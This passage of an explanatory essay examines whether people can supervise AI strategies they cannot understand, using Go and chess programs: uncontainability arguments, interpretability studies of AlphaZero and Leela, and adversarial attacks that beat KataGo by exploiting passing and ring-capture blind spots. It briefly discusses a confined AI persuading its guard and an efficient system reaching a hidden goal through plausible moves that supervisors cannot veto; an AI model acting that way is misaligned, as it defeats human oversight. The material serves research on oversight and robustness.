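The example depends on the person seeing only the diagram. In Arbital's version, nobody explains the device or switches it on. If someone switched it on, anyone in the room could feel that it worked. So people may be able to judge a strategy they do not understand if they can try it out safely and recognise a good result.

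However, a trial reveals only the effects that people notice. For decades, air conditioners used gases that damage the ozone layer. The people who built and used them did not know this, and testing whether the machines cooled a room could not have revealed it. A supervisor who tests a strategy by its results needs some idea of which results to look for and how long to wait for them.

It is also unclear whether Go offers a real case of strong uncontainability. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, people face it when they don't know all the rules of a domain, but Go players do know all the rules. Given enough time, they could in principle work out the consequences of any move, whereas people in the 11th century could not have learned about refrigerants through any amount of calculation. In 2016, the professionals did not know how certain positions tend to turn out. Yudkowsky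 allows for this difference when he writes that Go shows strong uncontainability "on a small scale", and that people should expect more of it where they do not fully know the rules.

How much a very capable system could surprise people depends on the subject. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives arguments on both sides. Chemists understand the rules of their field well enough to be confident that even a very capable system could not turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people have repeatedly been surprised by new ways of exploiting it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person guarding an AI system confined to a computer. He expects that the system's way of persuading the guard would look much more like magic than any of AlphaGo's moves.

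Strong uncontainability also makes it hard to limit the damage in advance. The worst result of a bad Go move is a lost game, but if people do not know how a plan outside the game works, they may not be able to say how large its effects could be, even when they think it will probably fail.

### Overruling a stronger player

A supervisor who dislikes a program's choice also has to consider which of them is more likely to be wrong. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls a system instrumentally efficient, relative to a person, if its strategy always achieves its goal at least as well as any strategy the person can think of. If the person prefers move X and such a system plays Y, then X was worse than the person thought or Y was better. The system may still fall short of perfect play, but the person cannot tell where. Yudkowsky compares this to share prices, which are often wrong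 in hindsight, although hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move.

He suggests thinking of an efficient system as a time machine that looks into the future and outputs whichever action best achieves its goals. Early chess programs had recognisable habits, such as moving the queen too often, that people could use to predict their mistakes. With an efficient program, the only useful explanation of a move is that it leads to a win.

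If a system is efficient, its supervisor has no good reason to veto a move as a poor way to reach the system's goal. The supervisor can still object to the goal itself, and an efficient system with the wrong goal is the kind that people would most need to stop. But the supervisor would struggle to tell from such a system's actions whether a strange move was a better way to reach the intended goal or a good way to reach a different one.

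Yudkowsky's essay applies the idea of efficiency to AlphaGo: "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." A day after he posted the essay, AlphaGo lost game 4. When the Future of Life Institute republished it that week, he added a note saying the loss had at least partially invalidated it. He described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs", playing many moves that only looked stupid and a few that really were. He used the name Kasparov Window for the range in which a program is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for people to understand and sometimes beat, and wrote that this range might be wider than he had thought.

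He maintained that everything he had written about efficiency still applied to chess programs. Arbital's claim is more cautious. It describes a modern chess program as efficient relative to an ordinary person, but not relative to an international grandmaster with hours to think, and adds that no system is known to be efficient outside very limited domains. Later tests on Go programs give further reasons for caution. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry objects that the safety problem does not fundamentally change when a system becomes smarter than people in every respect. A system that is smarter in only some respects could cause serious trouble, and people could still catch some of its errors.

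Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had shrunk steadily during the early games, even though professionals thought for long stretches that Lee was doing well. Suppose a player starts with a 50% chance of winning and loses one percentage point with each of 40 moves. None of these moves looks like an error, but the player ends up with a 10% chance. Observers who cannot see such small losses will not know that anything is wrong until the game is almost over.

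He did not think AlphaGo was hiding its strength. Although part of the program had first learned from human games, he thought it played as if its opponent were another AlphaGo and probably could not tell that it faced a person. He argued that people who compete with a more capable system do not always know they are losing. After game 4 he added that AlphaGo's games might have looked close because of a quirk of its search method, not because superhuman play looks that way in general. The worry about supervision holds under either explanation. People can stop a system in time only if they see some sign of trouble while stopping it would still help, and halfway through the second game the commentators could not tell who was ahead.

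### Checking and finding

People who can neither predict a system's actions nor judge them on sight may still be able to check them with the system's help. In chess, for example, a forced mate is a sequence that ends in checkmate whatever the opponent does. It can be hard to find, but a person who is shown the full solution can often check it in minutes.

Suppose White can force mate in three moves, and each side always has 35 legal moves, the average that Silver and colleagues give for chess. White moves three times and Black twice, so a brute-force search for the mate covers up to 35^5, or about 53 million, lines of play. A full solution gives White's move after every possible reply by Black, so someone checking it has to look only at Black's choices, which makes 35^2, or 1,225, lines. In practice, White's moves usually give check and leave Black with two or three legal replies, so there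 may be fewer than ten lines to check.

If the program names only White's first move, the checker still has to examine up to 35^4, or about 1.5 million, lines, so seeing the move helps much less than seeing the full proof. But even a full proof may be too long to check. If Black has three replies at each turn, the proof of a forced mate in 20 moves contains 3^19, or more than a billion, lines.

Most strong moves in chess and Go do not lead to a forced win that anyone could write down. According to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, chess programs normally provide a score for the position and a principal variation, which is the line of play the program calculates to be best for both sides. The variation doesn't show what happens if the opponent chooses one of the many other moves available, and it usually ends in a position that the person still has to judge, so checking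 a quiet move this way can be almost as hard as finding it.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin*, a later essay, that checking will fail in the cases that matter most. A powerful system searches options that people don't, and its outputs take effect through a real world that people do not fully understand. He thinks that if people can fully understand the effects of a system's plan before it acts, the system must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

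A strategy that people cannot predict is not always harder to supervise. For example, a beginner can verify a mate in three that only a master could find. Unpredictability is more likely to make supervision harder when a plan depends on facts people don't know, because nobody can list everything that might happen in response. How well people can check a plan therefore depends on whether it comes with a proof they can follow, and whether they know the rules well enough to trust that proof.

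Supervisors may only need to know whether an action is acceptable, not whether it is the best one. Someone supervising a trading program can enforce a limit on the size of its orders without understanding its strategy. Such a limit works when a simple property of the action makes it harmful. It would not catch a new form of price manipulation made up of many small orders that each look normal.

### The missing queen

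Some sceptics think the argument exaggerates what superior skill can do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, discuss AlphaZero in an appendix on what narrow AI systems can teach people about more general ones. They would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before losing one to all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. But by their count it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, and they argue that it would lose to a single grandmaster if it started without its queen.

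By one estimate, AlphaZero's rating is about 3,500 and a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. On those figures, losing the queen, worth roughly ten pawns, would reduce AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1,500. Its expected score against a grandmaster rated 2,500 would then be 1 / (1 + 10^(1000/400)), or about 0.003, equivalent to one win in roughly 300 games.

This is a calculation, not a match result. The value of one pawn in an otherwise equal game may not be a reliable guide to the value of ten, and the result would depend on how much time the players had. However, Shin's two wins against KataGo with a two-stone handicap suggest that a head start can make up for a large difference in skill.

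People do not have to outthink a system if they control enough of what it needs to act. Someone who can cut off its money or computing power has an advantage that does not depend on understanding its plans. But that advantage has to be large enough, and people have to keep it. When a chess program starts a game against a grandmaster without its queen, the grandmaster can see the advantage. Outside a game, it is harder to know how tightly to limit a system's access to resources to make up for a given difference in skill. People also have a reason to give a useful system more access over time.

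### Whether superhuman moves are comprehensible

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also dispute that superhuman play is beyond human understanding. In their view, experts can understand most of AlphaZero's moves, and many of the rare puzzling ones become clear after an expert plays through a few variations. AlphaZero controls the centre, protects its king and restricts its opponent's pieces, as people do, but more effectively and consistently. They expect the same of more capable systems, because these will face the same physical laws as people. For example, a superintelligent system asked how to make more paperclips would probably recommend good equipment, cheap metal and factories close to their supplies.

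They do not count how many moves experts understand, and they concede that even the world's best players cannot understand some of AlphaZero's moves, beyond seeing that the computer rates them highly. They also use a modest definition of "comprehensible". An expert must be able to give the advantages and disadvantages that make a move a leading candidate, but need not explain why it is better than another candidate.

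That level of understanding would help a supervisor catch a move with no apparent purpose. It would not help much against a system that repeatedly chose the second- or third-best candidate to reach a different goal, because an expert could give sensible reasons for every move. The expert's reasons may also differ from the system's. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that many superhuman systems appear to work in ways that differ substantially from human thinking. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about their imaginary match, the grandmasters could spend a day studying each of AlphaZero's moves, understand most of them, and still lose 100 games in a row.

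## Can people come to understand such strategies once they have seen them?

In 2017 DeepMind released 55 games that a later version of AlphaGo had played against itself, and professionals spent months studying them. Redmond, who had commentated on move 37, said it was so hard to "attach a story" to one of the openings that many players gave up. *Chasm of comprehension*, the 2017 essay that quotes him, concludes that people may never understand how the most powerful AI systems think.

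Researchers have since measured how much people have learned from such programs. Learning can mean copying a program's move, finding better moves after practising with the program, or explaining why a move is good. Copying is of little use to supervisors, who have to judge moves they have not seen before. Playing better helps them do that, and an explanation that others can check would help more.

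### Professional Go after 2016

Professionals' moves became more like the programs'. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves matched the algorithm's choices more often over time, with a steep rise from 2017, when the public gained access to such an algorithm. Standard opening sequences changed too. Some amateurs dropped old favourites because they had heard that programs rate them badly, though they could not follow all the reasons.

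It is harder to show that players became better at finding good moves themselves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo picked its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two. The quality score was:

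100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move scores 97%.

Average scores hardly changed between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains add up, a player gains about 18 percentage points during the opening against an opponent who has not improved.

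Shin and colleagues also identified the move in each game that first produced a sequence not found in the historical record. After 2016, these new moves started to come earlier in the game, although the growing record should have pushed them later. They also became much better, scoring 0.61 points below other moves before 2016 and only 0.09 points below afterwards.

The researchers tested whether players had achieved all this by memorising the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer match any earlier game by move 21. Players' replies to moves that departed from KataGo's preferred sequence improved too. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from program-against-program games to the historical record, as if they had been played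 before 2016, and the rise in new human moves hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. They are weaker evidence against memorisation of local patterns, because a familiar corner sequence can appear on an otherwise new board. The quality score also depends on KataGo, the same kind of program players practise with. If players learned a mistake from such programs and KataGo makes the same mistake, it would count as progress.

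*Computers and chess masters*, a paper on AI and elite players, describes two studies that make it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone does not prove. In the first, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. The gain then exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in under two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The second study compared Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, with players who had access. The army players did not improve significantly.

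Practising with a program therefore seems to have helped players much more than seeing AlphaGo's games. KataGo's developer similarly guesses that fast, consistent feedback on their own mistakes helped players more than any new strategy did, since people's later errors usually outweigh a small advantage from the opening.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People can improve by practising with a program even if its reasons are nothing like theirs. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated whether AlphaZero's network contains anything like human chess knowledge. They defined a concept as a rule that turns a chess position into a number. One simple rule gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others estimate how safe the king is or how freely the pieces can move. The team took many of these rules from an older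 version of Stockfish and wrote another 116 themselves.

For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. If a probe also works on the new positions, the layer contains information about the concept in a simple form. The researchers repeated this for every layer and for versions of AlphaZero saved at different points in training.

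The probes recovered many human concepts at least partly, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Many became much easier to recover after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero's piece values also became similar to those in chess books.

Accuracy typically rose over about the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off or fell. The later layers may be selecting the move or computing something that the human concepts do not cover. McGrath and colleagues also searched the activations for recurring patterns without using human labels, and they could not explain most of those they found in the later layers. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its internal measure of threats first moved closer to Stockfish's and then further away.

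A probe can find a concept in a network even if the network does not use it to evaluate positions. For example, the probes could recover from AlphaZero's early layers Stockfish's measure of the balance between different types of piece, but that measure had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluations. A supervisor who relied on the probe alone could easily give the wrong reason for a move.

### How a concept becomes a lesson

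Several of the same researchers then looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have, this time without starting from a human definition. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) treat a concept as a piece of useful knowledge that a set of weights on the network's activations can represent.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions are likely to involve something the program learned late in training. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and some clearly worse lines from the same search, and recorded the activations after each move. They then looked for weights for these activations that scored the preferred line above the worse lines at every step, while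 keeping as many weights as possible at zero.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) on a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the preferred line a score of 5 and the worse one a score of 1, so they are a candidate concept. A real layer can have more than 16,000 activations, which makes it easy to find weights that separate a few lines by coincidence. As a result, many candidates apply to only one position. Others represent something people already know.

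The researchers used two filters to remove these. The first tested whether another program could learn the concept. They found more positions in which the same weights separated good lines from bad ones. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned faster from such positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

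The second filter tested for novelty. The team fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and checked which set of activations could better reconstruct the concept's weights. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. These concepts are new only in the sense that AlphaZero's network represents them better with its own games than with human ones, so a grandmaster may still have had the same idea.

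### The test with four grandmasters

The four players in the teaching test ranked in the top 0.004% of rated players worldwide, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of the lines from its search, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

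| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. With results this spread out, it would be at least 0.3 if the concepts count as independent results. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error would indicate.

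It is also unclear what the players learned. The paper describes no comparison group of players who saw AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions, although the researchers made that kind of comparison with the student programs. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with players who always look for such moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

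Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The test supports this for some of the concepts that passed the filters. It provides little evidence about the many candidates that the researchers had already removed because a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn them.

### Looking ahead without a search

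Research on Leela Chess Zero shows that the distinction between a program's search, which a person can replay, and a network's instant judgement, which nobody can, is less clear than it might seem. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's policy network with the search switched off, using about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

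For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's choice of move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations for a single square with those from the changed position. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers weakened the correct first move, on average by enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. A probe of the network's activations could also predict the second move with 92% accuracy. The network had therefore computed part of the continuation before choosing the first move.

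*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network looks up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and considers more than one line. The probe's accuracy was low for the seventh move, and the results varied greatly with the type of position. Neither study found the complete procedure the network follows.

A network can also find the right move internally and then choose another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the solution but the final output was different. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. The network still showed signs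 of look-ahead in these puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and miss 129 that it had previously solved. Leela's full program also recovers such moves if it searches for long enough.

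A supervisor who finds a sensible calculation inside a network does not therefore know that it determined the network's choice. Someone who had read only the intermediate layers could have correctly described the winning line but wrongly predicted that the network would play it.

### Whether the reasons can be put into words

KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37 in words, and worries that a verbal explanation would satisfy people's curiosity without telling them much. He thinks the move rests on an overall feeling for which positions are better, and that professionals who would consider it today gained that feeling mostly through practice, not from reasons they could state. He was answering someone who hoped that strategies found by AI would be explainable, at least in principle, and who thought that most of those found so far were.

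One of the puzzles from the grandmaster study supports the more hopeful view. The natural move was to develop a bishop to e3. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop goes to g5 first and retreats to e3 as soon as Black attacks it with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and according to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the resulting position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

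This explanation is useful because a player can use it to predict when the plan would fail, and can test the prediction by moving the pawn back. Move 37 is much harder to explain in this way. Saying that it builds strength towards the centre isn't enough, because many bad shoulder hits on the fifth line also do this. To tell the good ones from the bad, a player would have to judge how much that strength is worth on a particular board, and KataGo's developer thinks people cannot put this judgement into words.

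The researchers could explain the move in the bishop puzzle, but they admit that it is not immediately clear what connects it to another puzzle grouped under the same concept based on AlphaZero's activations. Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Apparently, people can sometimes learn to use a concept that nobody can describe exactly.

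There may be no good reason behind some of a program's choices. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at a well-known position in the Ruy Lopez opening where many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. In two of the runs, the network gave one reply a probability of about 90% and the other less than 5%. In the other two runs, the preference was reversed. An expert asked to explain any one network's choice could easily give a convincing reason why one reply was better, even though the preference was probably an accident of training.

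### What a supervisor could use

Professional players took a year or more to improve by practising with programs. That is far too slow for someone who has to approve or block an unfamiliar move within a minute. Studying beforehand can still help, because a trained player may recognise the next example of a pattern almost at once. It helps less if the next system has learned to play differently, as the four versions of AlphaZero did in the Ruy Lopez.

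Go is unusually well suited to learning a program's strategies, since anyone can practise against a superhuman program and have it evaluate every move. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a still rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems.

A supervisor who learned every concept that passed Schut and colleagues' filters would still know only part of what affects AlphaZero's moves. The method searches for one concept at a time, although a plan may depend on several, and it misses any concept that a simple set of weights cannot represent. It also removes concepts that are hard to teach, which may be the ones a supervisor most needs help with.

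Even after the teaching, some of the world's best players failed to find AlphaZero's move in 27 of 51 puzzles. If they had supervised the program by vetoing every move that differed from their own choice, they would have blocked it more than half the time. They might have been better at judging a move than at finding it, but the experiment did not measure that. During the teaching, they saw only moves that AlphaZero rated best. A test of their ability to supervise would also have to present bad moves as AlphaZero's choices and ask the players which moves to reject.

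## Can a brilliant move be told apart from a mistake?

When a much stronger player makes a move that looks wrong, most people assume that they have missed something. That is a good assumption for a beginner watching a grandmaster, and it would always be correct if the stronger player were instrumentally efficient in Yudkowsky's sense. Testing it on game programs requires moves that both look wrong and are wrong, which superhuman programs rarely make in ordinary play. Since 2022, however, researchers have collected such blunders by training other programs to provoke them from KataGo.

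### Mistakes in solved games

Strictly speaking, a move is a mistake if it worsens the result the player would get if both sides played perfectly from then on. Computers can work out that result for some games smaller than Go and chess. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) uses two of these games to measure how far AlphaZero-style programs fall short of perfect play.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four discs wins. Kong and colleagues trained programs by self-play and compared their moves with those of a solver that gives the exact value of every position. In 60 games, 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5%) were among the solver's best, and every game included at least one weaker move. The first weaker move came, on average, at about the second move.

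The solver ranks a fast win above a slow one, so some of the mismatches may only have delayed a win, but others changed the result. In one game that the researchers traced move by move, the solver's evaluation switched repeatedly between a win, a draw and a loss.

The other game was Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player can win by leaving one row and one column of equal length and then copying every move the opponent makes. In sample games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the program found a winning move whenever there was one. On a 9 by 10 board, where copying no longer works, it found one only 61% of the time, and on a 10 by 11 board only 47%. Its first move was wrong in all 60 games on each of these two boards.

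Kong and colleagues also trained a version that learned from the solver's answers as well as from self-play. It played all 60 games on the 10-by-11 board without a mistake. But when the researchers tested it on 35 positions produced by random moves, it failed to find a best move in 6, possibly because perfect play never leads to such positions.

These are small games, and the researchers compared the programs with a solver, not with human players, so the results give no error rate for AlphaZero or KataGo. But a program that plays flawlessly in its normal games can evidently still make mistakes in positions that its own play never reaches.

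### Training an opponent to exploit one program

Go is far too large to solve, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for KataGo's mistakes by training an adversarial policy, a program that learns to exploit one system's weaknesses rather than to play well in general. Like any other player, it can only place stones or pass.

The researchers took the strongest KataGo network of the time and froze its weights so that it could not learn from its losses. The attacker started with random weights, played against this network and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

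The attacker's tree search used KataGo's own policy network to pick KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero's search models the opponent as another copy of AlphaZero. The attacker could therefore plan for the moves KataGo was likely to make, even where a good player would have moved differently. A more accurate version also simulated KataGo's search, but this multiplied the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo used, so the researchers used it only in some tests.

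A program that plays at random loses almost every game against KataGo and learns little from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo first, and moved to a later one whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Once the attacker could beat the latest network without search, they gradually let that network search more. The attacker also learned to predict which side would own each point at the end of the game, so it could learn even from games it lost.

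### Winning by passing

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the attacker took about 20 days on a single V100, a graphics chip often used in AI research. This was 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attack relies on the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Under the computer Go rules KataGo was using, every stone still on the board at that point counts as alive. The attacker takes a small corner and scatters a few stones through the large area KataGo controls. Those stones would not survive further play, but KataGo passes without capturing them. The attacker passes too, the game ends, and the stray stones prevent the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory.

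Human players finishing such a game would normally agree that the stray stones were lost and remove them, and under those rules KataGo would win easily. Someone watching with those rules in mind would see nothing wrong with its pass. The pass was a mistake only under the computer rules, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the outcome, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. The patch barely changed KataGo's strength in ordinary play. Without search, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

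### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a very different attacker, which uses what they call a cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the attacker can capture the ring by filling its last liberty. If the ring has 40 stones, KataGo loses 40 points and the attacker gains 40, a swing of about 80 points that KataGo cannot recover from.

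The original KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, but the cyclic attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits and 72% of 50 games when it had ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. But searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so more searching is not a practical defence. The attacker used only 600 visits per move and did no better with more.

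More searching averages out a network's errors only if some estimates are too high and others too low. If the estimates for 1,000 positions are each wrong by about ten percentage points in random directions, their average will be wrong by only about 0.3 points. But if they are all 50 points too high because the network treats the ring as safe in every position, the average will also be 50 points too high. More searching helps once it reaches positions where the capture is close enough for the network to recognise, which may explain why the attacker won less often at the highest visit counts.

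For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The attacker's network gave less confident estimates that changed much more slowly. A supervisor who relied on KataGo's estimates would have had no useful warning, because KataGo also estimates its chance at over 99% in many games it goes on to win. The attacker's estimates would have been a better guide, although the attacker is a far worse Go player.

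A person can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an internet Go server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat any opponent almost every time. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

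Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another superhuman program, ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Pelrine understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it.

Players had been studying their games with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. A long record of wins against ordinary opponents could not have revealed the problem with rings if those opponents hardly ever built the positions where it appears.

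### A champion that amateurs beat

The cyclic attacker loses to human amateurs, including beginners who played it during its month on a public server. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. This relation is non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors. Earlier research had suggested that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger, because a player who is better than one strong opponent is usually better than the others too.

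Elo ratings cannot describe such results because they give each player a single number. The attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(97.3 / 2.7), or about 620 rating points. But its games against amateurs put it well below them, and they are far below KataGo. Anyone who had rated the attacker on those games would have confidently predicted that KataGo would win. Knowing who is stronger therefore helps to predict the winner only if the players' earlier opponents resemble the one they face now.

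KataGo's training site says that the games used to rate new versions involve a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". It also says the ratings may still be slightly inflated because KataGo's networks play only one another.

Many of the attacker's moves would lose against a competent amateur, so they are mistakes by the strict definition, but they are very effective against KataGo. A spectator may correctly judge one of them to be terrible and still wrongly predict who will win.

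### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on some games that started with a cyclic attack already under way. These made up 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped working, and it lost all 50 games against a later KataGo network that used only 32 search visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, using about half as much computing as its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

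Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. They wanted a program that people could not catch making blunders they would easily avoid, and one that nobody could reliably beat with an attacker trained with little compute. The table shows how the new attackers did against each defence.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits for the defender | Attacker's win rate |
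|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023 network) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training (December 2023 network) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024 network) | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
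| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network had trained on more attack positions than the one Wang and colleagues tested, including some that Go players had found online. A new attacker beat it with a gift attack, which does not involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. After the attacker captures them, KataGo needs to recapture a stone, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. One of the attacker's lost groups then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. KataGo was using 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. The attacker had needed only 6% as much computing as KataGo. The gift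 attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both successful attacks to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that used a larger, more elongated ring to beat the May network.

The second defence was a contest in nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained until it could beat the new defender or had used up its computing allowance. After a round, the defender usually lost only a few per cent of games to the attacker it had trained against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using 26% as much computing as the defender had used in total.

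Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the contest. With less than 5% of the defender's computing, it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, but only 4% when the defender used 4,096. The contest therefore made more searching a much better defence against this attacker than it had been for the original KataGo.

A sample game from this attack, on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, shows how hard it can be to say which move was the mistake. The defender repeatedly forms bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. Players value them because the opponent cannot easily cut them. The first joint appears at move 24, and by move 102 the joints are part of a large ring. A supervisor who approved or rejected one move at a time would have had little reason to object to the early joints, which became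 dangerous only because the defender later misjudged the ring.

The third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from neighbouring points on the board. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly, so it might be better at recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained one from its own self-play games. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Even with twice that many visits, it lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic attacker.

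FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, calls this program superhuman in its summary *Beyond the Board*, but the project's page *Vision transformer* describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. The experiment therefore shows that a strong transformer can have the same weakness, but not whether a much stronger one would. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that the cyclic attack succeeded much less often against it than against the usual kind of network, where the success rate averaged 70%. According to Tseng and colleagues, the mixed network was still vulnerable.

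### One weakness or many

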